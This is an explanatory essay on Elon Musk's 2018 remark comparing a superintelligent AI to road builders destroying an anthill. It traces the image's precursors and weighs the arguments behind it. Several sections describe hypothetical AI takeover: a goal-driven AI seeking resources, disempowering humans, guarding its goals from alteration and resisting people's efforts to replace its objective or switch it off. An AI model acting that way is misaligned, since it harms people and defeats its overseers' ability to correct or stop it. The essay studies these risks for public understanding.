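# Elon Musk's comparison of AI and humanity to road builders and an anthill

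## What did Musk say about the road and the anthill?

In April 2018 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said in a documentary about artificial intelligence that if people happen to stand between an AI and its goal, the AI "will destroy humanity as a matter of course without even thinking about it." He compared this to people building a road who find an anthill on the route: "We don't hate ants, we're just building a road. So, goodbye, anthill." This wording comes from Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, a news report from the week the film came out.

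Musk was making the indifference argument, that a powerful AI could destroy humanity without hating it if people obstructed its goal and that goal gave their survival no weight. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, made the same case on the podcast Clearer Thinking without the anthill comparison. He does not expect an AI to hate anyone, but he expects it to seek energy and other resources, since these help with whatever goal it has, and to disempower any other intelligent beings in its way. Leahy also explains why people and a powerful AI would come into conflict, whereas in Musk's remark humanity "just happens" to be in the way.

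Musk had in mind a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it slightly more strictly in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, as a machine that beats the best humans at every mental task. The difference hardly matters for Musk's comparison, which only requires an AI strong enough that people cannot stop it. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people want from it. In Musk's comparison, an aligned AI would be like a road builder who takes the road around the anthill.

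### The film

The documentary is *Do You Trust This Computer?*, by Chris Paine, who had earlier made *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006) and its sequel. The 78-minute film came out on 5 April 2018 and is dedicated to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died three weeks earlier and had made his own anthill comparison. Musk is one of many interviewees. On its page for the film, the distributor, ROCO Films, also lists the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and Jonathan Nolan, who co-ran the television series *Westworld*, and describes the film as covering job automation, medical diagnosis and military operations.

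CleanTechnica's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2018) recounts that one of the early clips Paine shows is the scene from *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the ship's computer, HAL, refuses to let an astronaut back aboard, having concluded that killing the crew fits its mission as it understands it. This is close to Musk's point, since HAL has a goal and the crew are in the way. But HAL thinks about the crew a good deal, whereas Musk's AI destroys humanity without thinking about it.

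Musk appeared in the film and also promoted it. He paid for free streaming over its first weekend, and early on Friday 6 April he posted an invitation to watch it until Sunday night, adding that "nothing will affect the future of humanity more than digital super-intelligence." Ducharme (2018) reproduced the post in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* for Fortune. By Monday, The Loop's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) was directing readers to a $3.99 rental. Musk's sponsorship has some bearing on how to take his remark, because documentary editors cut interviews down and can make a stray line stand for a speaker's opinion. He did not complain of this when he recommended the finished film to his followers.

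### The immortal dictator

Musk gave another warning in the same film that is easy to confuse with the anthill comparison. He said that if one company or a small group built a "godlike digital super-intelligence", "they could take over the world." He argued that an evil human dictator at least dies, but an AI would not, and the world would be left with "an immortal dictator, from which we could never escape."

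Musk first describes the dictator as people who take over the world by means of an AI, and later as the AI itself. In both versions he is worried about humanity being ruled. Humanity survives under the immortal dictator, which is why the permanence is so bad. The road builders, however, want neither obedience nor labour from the ants, and no ants are left when the road is finished.

The two dangers also call for different remedies. Musk had already raised the problem of concentrated power at the 2016 Code Conference, a technology event in California. According to Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*, he said that AI should not be "concentrated in the power of a few" and warned of what a despot might do with it. He pointed to OpenAI, the research organisation he had helped to found, as a way of spreading the technology around. That is a sensible remedy for dictatorship. Indifference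 calls for alignment, and distributing AI does much less to address it, because ants are no safer with ten road companies than with one unless the companies police each other.

Live Science blurred the distinction between Musk's warning about an AI dictator and his anthill remark. Its reporter linked the two by writing that the "AI-dictator" would not have to be evil to threaten humanity, only determined. "Determined" is the reporter's word, and it could lead readers to think that the anthill remark describes how a machine tyrant behaves. Musk's other images encouraged the same confusion because they suggest malice or a wish to rule, and the anthill suggests neither. In 2014 he had likened work on AI to "summoning the demon", and on the day he advertised Paine's film he also posted a line that he credited to Mary Shelley, "You are my creator, but I am your master."

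### Two versions of the wording

A second report, Fox Business' *Elon Musk*, prints a somewhat different text. Its quotation begins, "AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity." Live Science only paraphrases that point and starts its quotation with the AI's goal. Fox Business omits "No hard feelings", which Live Science places between the destruction of humanity and the road. The texts also differ in smaller ways. For example, humanity "just happens to be in the way" in one and "is in the way" in the other.

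Neither outlet has the whole remark. The film's soundtrack would settle the wording, but the most likely reconstruction takes the opening sentence from Fox Business and the rest from Live Science. Fox Business gets the film's title wrong (*Do You Trust Your Computer?*), rounds its length up to 80 minutes and credits Business Insider for the dictator quotation, all of which suggests that its writer relied on secondhand sources. Its text is also smoother than speech usually is. Ducharme, in a third outlet, quotes the phrase "godlike digital super-intelligence", as Live Science does, but Fox Business omits "digital". Musk also mentioned "hard feelings" again when he repeated the ant comparison in 2020, so the phrase was evidently part of how he told it.

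Most of these variants are trivial, but omitting the first sentence matters because it states the point of the comparison, that AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity. When the quotation begins with "If AI has a goal", readers have to infer this from the ants, and the phrase they remember is "will destroy humanity". Ducharme's article cuts even more. It includes the immortal dictator but leaves out the anthill.

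### House cats and highways

Musk explained the comparison on 28 September 2020 on *Sway*, a New York Times podcast hosted by the technology journalist Kara Swisher. The episode, The New York Times' *Elon Musk* (2020), took the rest of its title, "A.I. Doesn't Need to Hate Us to Destroy Us", from his answer. Picciano's *Elon Musk Podcast*, a post on a City University of New York blog, gives the text of the exchange.

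Swisher began by saying that Musk had told her years before that AI would treat us like house cats, because it would be too smart to hate us. Later, at his office, she said, he had "switched it to anthills". In her retelling, a person who comes across an anthill leaves it alone unless they are "kind of a jerk", but people building a highway go straight over it.

Musk's comparison of people to house cats almost certainly goes back to the Code Conference, where he spoke on 1 June 2016 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Elon Musk shares views on tech, cars, and life during Code Conference*). Teslarati's *Elon Musk to discuss Tesla, SpaceX, Twitter and more* (2018) records that Swisher was one of his two interviewers there. Musk told them that at any rate of progress in AI "we'll be left behind", and that people would be so far below the machines in intelligence "that we would be like a pet. Like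 a house cat" (techyes, *Neural lace cyborgs elon musk*). He called this the "benign" scenario (TheJournal.ie, *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us*), but added, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat" (ScienceAlert, *Elon Musk says we're going to need brain implants*). He proposed adding a digital layer to the human brain that would work with the cortex much as the cortex works with the older limbic system.

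Swisher's word "switched" could therefore mislead, because the cat and the ant describe different futures, and Musk kept using the cat after he had introduced the ants. A house cat has lower status than its far cleverer owner, but the owner feeds it and is fond of it. A superintelligence might be equally far above us in both comparisons, but in the ant comparison it wouldn't care about us. In an interview that Swisher published in November 2018, seven months after the film, Musk put the gap between a future AI and a human at about that "between a person and a cat, maybe bigger." He was using the cat there to measure intelligence and made no claim about how the AI would treat anyone.

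In Swisher's retelling, unlike the film version, the walker leaves the anthill alone unless he is a jerk. Human indifference is mostly harmless to ants. Enormous numbers of them live under the feet of people who never think about them, and indifference kills them only where somebody wants the ground. Musk's 2018 wording starts with the road already under way and the anthill on its route, so it leaves out the many anthills that no road touches. We can't tell from the comparison whether humanity would be more like the anthill under the highway or the one in the next field.

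The date of the office conversation matters because if it took place before April 2018, Musk's use of the ants would predate the film. The conversation was plausibly that same November interview for *Recode Decode*, Swisher's podcast at the technology site Recode, but this is unproven. GeekWire describes the interview as an 80-minute session on Halloween 2018, which Swisher got after months of cajoling. itbehere's *Elon Musk Culminates "Worst Year of Career" By Trashing Saudis, Apple, Ford* places it at Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, which fits "your office" well. However, Piper (2018) wrote up the AI part of the interview for Vox on the day it appeared, in *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*, and the quotations in NowComment's copy include the person and the cat but no anthill. Piper was selecting, so the ants may have come up elsewhere in the 80 minutes. Swisher may equally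 have been remembering a talk that nobody recorded. She and Musk had known each other since the late 1990s, and according to Magzter's *THE INSIDER*, a review of her memoir, they dealt with each other through informal emails and texts as well as in public interviews.

### "A risk not a prediction"

Musk's reply to Swisher is the closest thing to an official explanation of the anthill remark. He said he had been "just pointing out" that AI "does not need to hate us to destroy us." If an AI decided to go in a particular direction and we were in the way, he said, it would roll over us with no hard feelings, as we would an anthill in the path of a road. He added, "It's a risk not a prediction."

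This is less at odds with "will destroy humanity" than it first appears, because the 2018 sentence is conditional. Musk said what would follow if an AI had a goal and humanity stood in its way, not that this would happen. The chance of humanity dying this way is the chance of such a conflict multiplied by the chance that the AI would then go ahead. In the film, Musk treated the second as practically certain and did not address the first. Two years later, he made it explicit that he was making no claim about the first. He also changed "will" to "would", which fits a conditional claim better.

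The 2018 remark sounds categorical partly because of what surrounds it. In the same film, Musk said that we are "rapidly headed toward digital superintelligence that far exceeds any human" and called this pretty obvious. This prediction is unconditional, and a viewer who then hears that AI "will destroy humanity" can easily assume Musk is just as confident about that. On *Sway*, he was still sure about capability, saying that the potential for intelligence is far greater in computers than in biology, but he was more guarded about the outcome.

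Musk had spoken in terms of probability before and after the film, so his 2020 reply to Swisher was not a retreat under questioning. In 2016 he described his aim as "trying to increase the probability that the future will be good." In November 2018 he recommended a government committee that would spend a year or two gaining insight into AI, then write rules with industry to give "the highest probability for a safe advent of AI". He did not think anyone was setting one up. He would have had little reason to recommend such a committee if he thought destruction was certain. But he gave no number for the risk in the film or in his reply to Swisher, and "a risk not a prediction" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two.

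## Who made the comparison before Musk?

Writers had been comparing humanity to ants in the path of something stronger for more than a century before Paine's film. The best-known early case is in H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898). After Martian invaders have beaten the British army, a surviving artilleryman tells the narrator that it "never was a war, any more than there's war between man and ants" (chapter "The Man on Putney Hill," Standard Ebooks edition). Ants build cities and have wars and revolutions, he says, "until the men want them out of the way."

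The artilleryman's comparison already contains most of Musk's anthill remark. The gap in power is too wide to call the conflict a war, and the ants are destroyed only because they are in the way. But Wells then adds a difference: "We're eatable ants." The Martians want people for food as well as wanting them out of the way. Later writers on AI mostly treated humanity as either an obstacle or a raw material, not both.

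The artilleryman in Wells's *The War of the Worlds* plans to survive by staying out of the Martians' way, like ants whose anthill is not on the road builders' route. He wants people to move into London's drains, steal nothing and leave whenever they are in the way, because the Martians "won't hunt us down if they have all they want" and think of us as harmless vermin. This is an odd hope because the Martians eat people, and he expects them to cage, fatten and breed less careful Londoners. He thinks they may even "make pets of some of them", so the same conversation anticipates both Musk's anthill comparison and his comparison of people to house cats.

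Wells's narrator soon begins to doubt the artilleryman's whole scheme, because the man has spent a week digging a burrow that the narrator could have dug in a day. But he never disputes the comparison of humans to ants. Earlier in the chapter, being on the weaker side has taught him pity for the "witless souls that suffer our dominion." Musk's version works only if the listener finds the loss of an anthill unremarkable, so it leaves no room for pity.

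### Atoms

People were worrying about machines before Wells wrote. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) gives a timeline of early arguments that AI could be catastrophic. (lukeprog is the username of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that Soares now heads.) The timeline runs from Samuel Butler's warning in 1863 that machines would leave us "the inferior race" to 1993, and no entry mentions ants. This is weak evidence that nobody had used them, because Muehlhauser calls the timeline incomplete and was collecting ideas, not figures of speech. The entry closest to Musk's comparison is from 1970, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines taking over and people becoming "redundant and ultimately extinct". As in Musk's comparison, the machines aren't hostile, but Good's people die out because they are no longer needed, not because they are in the way.

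The formula that the AI does not hate you comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute. He wrote in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a 2008 book that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else." A draft of the chapter was in circulation by about 2006. He also gave evolution as an example of an indifferent process that already exists, writing that it bears people neither goodwill nor hatred but still won't "leave you alone."

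Yudkowsky's sentence does not mention ants, and it differs from Musk's comparison in what the AI wants. Road builders want only the ground, so the colony lives if the surveyor moves the route fifty metres. An AI that wants atoms wants what people are made of, so moving out of its way does not protect them for long. Yudkowsky made this more exact in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. As Caplan (2016) quoted him, a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, "doesn't hate you", but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, the paperclips it could have made out of you. Yudkowsky listed this under instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources.

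The "opportunity cost" argument requires readers to accept more than Musk's comparison does. Human bodies are a negligible share of the matter on Earth, so an AI would gain very little by using them. On Yudkowsky's account, that small gain is enough if the AI puts no value at all on people. Musk's comparison relies on a familiar sight, a road, rather than a machine that turns people into paperclips, which nobody has seen.

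Around 2012, about six years before the film, Alexander Kruel made the indifference argument almost word for word in a comment on the science-fiction writer Peter Watts's blog. Commenting under the post *Pursuant to Last Post's Comment Thread about Machine Suffering…*, he wrote that an AI becomes a danger once its goals conflict with what people value or with the resources they need, including "the atoms our bodies are made of". If it were clever enough, he wrote, it would kill everyone, "not because it hates us but because it doesn't care about us."

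### What Musk was reading in 2014

Musk had shown public interest in the subject by 3 August 2014, when he told his Twitter followers that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced that post and another from the same day, in which Musk hoped that we are "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, Musk made his comments after reading Bostrom's book, which had not yet come out in the United States. In October 2014, The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* noted that he had also recommended James Barrat's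 *Our Final Invention*.

Bostrom argues at length that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could be fatal to humanity, so Musk knew the argument behind the anthill remark by the summer of 2014. But he used different images that year. He spoke of a boot loader and a demon, and said that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" next to what is possible. The boot loader is the closest of these to the ants because it involves no malice, but it is more like Good's idea of redundancy, since humanity has done its job and the system no longer needs it.

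Geoff Olson, a Vancouver newspaper columnist, connected Musk's boot loader post with ants almost at once. He was levelling the sunken paving stones of his garden walkway when he lifted one and found an ant colony underneath. He apologised to the ants and poured sand over them. Later that day he saw the post, and he wrote about both in *Machines making people look like ants*. He had felt benign toward the ants, he wrote, "but I buried their city-complex anyway."

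Of the comparisons in this history that predate Musk's, Olson's column comes closest to a road and an anthill. A man paving a garden path destroys the city of the ants underneath, though he wishes them no harm, and Olson uses the episode to discuss AI. Musk is unlikely to have read a local column from Vancouver. But if Olson thought of the image, others could have too, and an earlier version with an actual road may well exist.

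### The anthill in the flood zone

The most famous version before the film was Stephen Hawking's, from a Reddit question-and-answer session whose answers came out in October 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted the exchange, which begins with a long question from someone who teaches AI. The teacher wrote that every class ends up having "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher argued that the press overblows the danger and that the real trouble is the kind found in any complex code, which does unexpected things in unusual cases. Software, the teacher said, has no motives or evil morality and is ruthlessly optimising a function that people wrote. But students kept bringing up the views of Hawking "(and Elon Musk's)", which the media presented as a belief in "evil AI", and the teacher asked whether the two positions could be reconciled.

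Hawking said they could. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, and a superintelligence whose goals aren't aligned with ours would be extremely good at achieving them. He compared it to someone who is presumably no "evil ant-hater" but runs a hydroelectric green energy project. If an anthill is in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants." He asked the teacher to encourage students to think about how to make AI beneficial as well as how to make it.

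So Hawking used the ants to correct a caricature associated with Musk. He was agreeing with someone who thought the alarm was overdone, and he conceded that the software would have no evil intentions, which makes the comparison sound less like an alarm than it does on its own. His version also gives the project a good cause, green energy, which Wells's and Yudkowsky's versions lack. The engineer may be an admirable person by human standards, but the ants still die because those standards don't cover ants.

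Elsewhere in the session, Hawking came closer to Yudkowsky's picture. When asked what drives an AI might have, he cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal was, which could cause problems "for humans whose resources get taken away." In that answer, people are the owners of resources the AI would take, rather than an obstacle or a raw material.

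Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who posted Hawking's answers, told the same story that month in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, David Pogue's interview with him in the October 2015 issue of Scientific American. Tegmark asks Pogue whether he would stomp on an ant on the sidewalk "just for kicks", and Pogue says no. Tegmark then asks him to suppose that he is in charge of a big hydroelectric plant that will bring green energy to a large region, and that just before turning the water on he finds an anthill in the middle of the flood zone. If Pogue floods it, Tegmark explains, it is because his goals aren't aligned with the ants' and he is more powerful, not because he is "an evil ant-killer".

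These two versions share too many details to have been invented independently. Both mention ants, a hydroelectric scheme, green energy and a denial of being evil to ants, then express a wish that humanity not end up in the ants' position. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, and Hawking was on its scientific advisory board. They had also written a 2014 article about AI with two other scientists.

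It is harder to tell whether Hawking or Tegmark had the comparison first. The magazine's month and the date of Tegmark's post, 12 October, don't show which version became public first. Tegmark must have spoken to Pogue some time before the issue went to press, so he probably had the example before Hawking's answer was public. He also tells it loosely, as if he was used to saying it aloud. Hawking is therefore somewhat more likely to have got it from Tegmark than Tegmark from Hawking, though both may have got it from a third person.

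### Building sites and paved forests

A year later Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, made the comparison to a much larger audience in a TED talk. In the text version, Harris (2016), *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, he says we don't hate ants and sometimes take pains not to harm them. But when they get in the way of something we want, such as a new building, "we annihilate them without a qualm." He worries that machines, conscious or not, could one day treat us "with similar disregard".

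Harris replaced the dam with a building site, which brought the comparison close to Musk's. Flooding a valley is rare, and in Tegmark's version the engineer in charge discovers the anthill and has a moment to decide. Builders put up houses everywhere, and most never look for anthills. Harris's "without a qualm" still implies that there was something to have a qualm about, and Musk went further by saying "without even thinking about it". Harris also made a stronger claim than Hawking, who had said only that we would be in trouble. Harris said that when machines are so much more competent than we are, "the slightest divergence" between their goals and ours could destroy us.

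The physicist Michio Kaku made a similar point about aliens in 2018, the year of the film. In an answer printed by Inverse, he said aliens would probably be peaceful but could still harm us if they were indifferent to us and we stood in their way, as a developer is a danger to forest animals. IFLScience gives a fuller version, in which hunters are a threat to a deer but the real danger is the developer who might pave over the forest. This version includes both halves of Wells's comparison, the hunter who wants the animal and the developer who wants the land.

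Kaku credited Wells, though not quite accurately. He said that to the Martians in the novel "we were just in the way", but they also fed on humans. Quotations that circulate under Kaku's name also describe a highway beside an anthill, but their point is usually that ants could not understand what a highway is, and Musk's comparison doesn't depend on that.

### Did Musk borrow it?

Hawking, Tegmark and Harris had all publicly compared humanity facing AI to an anthill in the way of construction at least eighteen months before the film. Each says that people bear ants no ill will, then introduces a project, then casually mentions the ants' destruction. Musk followed the same order, with "We don't hate ants", then the road, then "goodbye, anthill". The version that Swisher remembered is even closer to Tegmark's, because it opens with a person who wouldn't kick an anthill for no reason. This shared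 structure is better evidence of borrowing than the choice of ants, since ants are an obvious example of a small animal that people kill without noticing.

Musk also had plenty of opportunity to hear the comparison. He had given $10 million for research on AI safety, which the Future of Life Institute distributed, and $1.5 million of it was going to a centre directed by Bostrom, according to Brundage (2015), *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book. Musk and Hawking signed the same open letter on AI in 2015. The institute's website published Hawking's anthill answer and later, in October 2016, a report of Harris's talk that quoted the passage about ants, Davey (2016), *Sam Harris TED Talk*. Ideas evidently passed between Harris and Musk's circle as well. In the talk, Harris mocks a proposal to implant AI in our brains, with people serving as its "limbic systems". Musk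 had suggested a digital layer for the brain in much the same terms at the Code Conference in June 2016.

The timing also fits, since Musk spoke of demons and house cats in the statements reporters picked up in 2014 and 2016, and of ants only later. But none of this shows that he saw a particular version. He named no source in the quoted parts of the film or in his reply to Swisher, and because he had read Bostrom in 2014, he already had the argument and needed only an illustration. He probably picked up the ants, directly or at second hand, from the people around the institute, but he may have added the road himself.

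## Does the comparison show that AI would destroy humanity?

No, the comparison shows only that the strong can destroy the weak without hating them, which hardly anyone disputes. To conclude that AI would destroy humanity, Musk needs four premises: the AI pursues a goal, the goal gives human survival no weight, people stand in its way, and the AI has the power to remove them. If all four are true, the conclusion follows almost automatically, so disagreements about the remark are really about these premises.

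Musk said what would happen if an AI had a goal and humanity was in the way, which is why he could later call the claim "a risk not a prediction". He did not state two further assumptions, that the AI would place no value on humanity and that it would be able to destroy it. Listeners supply both because they know that a bulldozer can flatten an anthill and that the driver places no value on the anthill. Whether either assumption is true of AI is disputed.

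The premise that the AI has a goal is the easiest to accept, since AI agents already work on assigned tasks for hours. Musk more or less assumes the premise about power, because he was talking about a superintelligence. Most of the theory is about why the AI's goal might give no weight to humans, and why we would be in its way.

### Clever without caring

People who argue that an AI's goal might give our survival no weight usually cite the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a high level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind with any amount of that skill could have the goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi.

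Bostrom argues that a very intelligent AI might fail to discover that human life matters. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, he says, an agent could be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. The argument is right, but it depends partly on a narrow definition of intelligence.

The thesis is also only about what is possible. A superintelligence that cared only about calculating pi could exist, and so could a benevolent one. To argue that the risk is serious, Bostrom adds that the pi-calculator is "probably technically easier" to build because its goal is so simple. That was a fair guess in 2012, but it is less obvious today because companies train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, which may pass on some human concerns along with the skills. Bostrom allowed that an AI made from a human template might inherit human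 motives, though he was thinking of a copied brain.

### Why people would be in the way

In Musk's version, humanity "just happens" to be in the way. Under instrumental convergence, the conflict would be less accidental. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) made the argument about survival and resources that Hawking later cited. Bostrom argues that some intermediate steps raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably take them. The pi-calculator needs computers and energy, and it has to keep running. People also use energy, and they might switch the calculator off.

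Bostrom notes that people might be threats to such an AI and are certainly physical resources. Ants are neither to a road builder, so the comparison understates how much reason an AI might have to act against us. It also overstates how easily the AI would win, because if people can threaten the AI, they are not yet as helpless as ants.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted." This definition leaves room for alignment. If designers can counteract the tendency to grab resources, an AI can pursue a goal without coming into conflict with humans, but we can't tell from the theory alone how hard that is.

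### The price of a detour

Whether a road planner spares an anthill depends on how much they value it. In an invented example, a road costs $1 million per kilometre. The direct route is 10 km long and goes through an anthill, and a detour round it is 10.2 km long, so sparing the ants costs an extra $200,000. The planner would build through the anthill unless they valued it at more than that.

A planner who values the anthill at $5,000 also goes through it, so a planner can destroy the anthill without being completely indifferent to it. But this planner would go round if the detour were only four metres, which would cost $4,000, while a planner who gives the anthill no value would still go straight through. Placing even a small value on the weaker party matters a great deal when sparing it takes few resources, and a superintelligence with vast resources might need only a very small share of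 them to spare humanity.

The law can also make builders take ants into account. Germany protects several species of wood ant, and builders have the nests moved before work starts. Under guidance from Schwandorf in Bavaria, only experts with an exemption from the conservation authority may move a colony, and they must take it at least 300 metres away because the ants may otherwise walk back. Berlinboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025) describes a single nest holding up a development of 2,500 homes in Berlin. The district refused to let the developer move the nest until the following spring, because it was too late for the ants to settle in elsewhere before winter.

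Tesla was one of the builders that faced these rules. In February 2020, it cleared 92 hectares of forest near Berlin for a factory. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) reported that Tesla would have to relocate forest ants and that workers would dig out the colonies with "shovels and little diggers". Clean Energy Wire also reported the plan, which was among the environmental measures Tesla had published. Both reports describe the relocation as planned, not completed. Seven months after the clearing, Musk repeated the anthill comparison in an interview.

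Tesla didn't have to care about ants to make this plan, because it wanted a factory and the authorities could have stopped it. Indifferent builders behave quite well when somebody stronger penalizes them for destroying anthills, but nobody could enforce such penalties against a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

### Most anthills survive

Ants still thrive despite road building, which weakens the comparison as evidence that AI would destroy humanity. Suppose a road 20 metres wide runs for 10 kilometres through a district of 100 square kilometres. It covers 0.2 square kilometres, or 0.2% of the district. If the anthills are evenly spread, 998 out of every 1,000 survive, even if the planner cares nothing for them.

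For the ants to die out, the planner has to keep building. If the paved area doubled every year, it would cover the whole district after nine years. So the argument for extinction needs a further premise, that the demands of the AI's goal keep growing until they reach everyone. (A builder could also kill the ants without taking their ground, for example by poisoning the district's water, but this too takes far more than one road.)

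Bostrom gives reasons to expect such growth. A superintelligence with mature technology could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including more computing power and stronger defences, and could keep finding uses for more resources even when each addition helped very little. Modest goals don't obviously prevent this. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to keep checking the count.

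The paperclip case assumes that the AI is a strict maximiser, for which any tiny gain in certainty is worth having, and that the extra checking has no relevant downside. An AI that stopped once it was 99.9% sure would leave the rest of the district alone. Bostrom also accepts that rivals of similar power could make expansion not worthwhile, and that such strategic complications are poorly understood. The growth premise is plausible for some kinds of AI, but the anthill comparison doesn't support it, because roads end.

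### What happens to things the objective omits

The road planner's instructions mention length and cost but not ants. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about objectives with omissions like this. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and are better off with more of each, but a robot is given an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually can't raise one attribute without lowering another.

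If the robot settles in some state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

That may be bearable if the minimum is bearable. The main theorem needs two conditions to guarantee something worse. First, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either physically impossible or bad for people. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Given the first condition, for any level of well-being, however dreadful, there is some depth such that if an omitted attribute can fall that far, optimising the objective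 eventually takes people below that level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its objective includes only two of the four. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, and it ends below its starting point whichever two they choose. This early improvement, which has no parallel in the anthill comparison, is worrying because people who tested such a system briefly would like the results.

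The theorem supports the indifference argument better than the orthogonality thesis does, because it derives harm from an ordinary oversight instead of showing that a strange goal is possible. Designers would be unlikely to forget human survival, but they might forget something it depends on. However, "worse off" in the theorem doesn't have to mean dead. The model also assumes that the robot optimises for ever, which builds in the growth premise, and that nobody can change its objective.

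Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing these assumptions removes the guarantee of harm. One remedy is to make the robot hold constant every attribute left out of its objective, which is hard when nobody has a complete list of them. The other is for people to replace the objective at regular intervals as the world changes. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with the replacement. If the robot can be wasteful, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Non-interference would be hard to secure from a superintelligence, because Bostrom also expects almost any agent to favour protecting its own goals from alteration.

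### Ants did not design us

Ants had no part in making people and cannot change a road builder's indifference to them. People choose an AI's training, test the result and can train it again, so an AI's indifference to us would be the outcome of a process that we ran. I think most readers who distrust the comparison have this difference in mind, and they are right that it matters.

Designing AI may not be enough to keep humanity safe, however. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer grants that the analogy is "very much broken" because AI is "of our own creation". He then imagines that ants had managed to align humans with their interests, and writes short memoirs by these humans. In one, people build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, but when a disease starts killing the ants, they don't know what to do because their work never included studying disease.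 In another, people find killing anteaters near a colony so satisfying that they farm anteaters, drop them beside the ants and spear them, though sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first. In a later memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them off at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer argues that the ants' concepts are too poor to guide humans well, and that ours may be too poor to guide a superintelligence. This gives little support to Musk's conclusion, because the people in the memoirs are devoted to the ants, but it makes the fact that we design the AI less reassuring. The difficulty is worst if AI ends up as far above us as we are above ants. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers imagine something less extreme, such as an AI that far surpasses people only in speed or engineering, and he thinks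 that could be disastrous too. Musk's argument only requires an AI powerful enough to remove us, which would not need to be that far above us.

### "We don't trade with ants"

People often argue that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) objects that ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or spotting leaks, and that we can't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which costs around $3 in sugar, and that for about $5 a day it could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean.

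An AI can talk to us, whereas road builders can't talk to ants. Grace points out that even a very simple message would change things for ants, such as an offer not to kill them if they go somewhere else. Musk's road builders could then ask the colony to move, which would save both sides trouble. Talking helps less against an AI that wants our atoms, as in Yudkowsky's version.

Grace concedes that AI may eventually do everything people can do, and we would then have little to sell. Bostrom's objection is more fundamental. An agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal will stop when it expects to do better by destroying us, and its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn." Trade could therefore protect people for a while, perhaps a long while, but it can't replace a goal that places some value on them. Musk later offered a different reason for an AI to keep us, that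 it would find humans interesting, and such an AI would place some value on our survival.

### Not knowing and not caring

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now*, published two months before Paine's film, that these stories require an AI smart enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding basic things. He considered weighing conflicting goals part of intelligence, so he thought a real superintelligence would not pursue one instruction and forget everything else. He also doubted that people clever enough to build such a machine would give it control of the world without testing it.

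Pinker's objection is a good one against the fear of a machine that misunderstands its instructions. But the road builder in Musk's comparison makes no mistake. He can see the anthill, and he could know everything about ants without wanting to save them. Intelligence helps an agent balance its existing goals but doesn't give it new ones. Pinker says that being smart is different from wanting something, which is close to the orthogonality thesis.

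Musk's phrase "without even thinking about it" weakens the indifference argument because it suggests that the AI would fail to notice us. A superintelligence would certainly notice the species that built it and that could try to shut it down.

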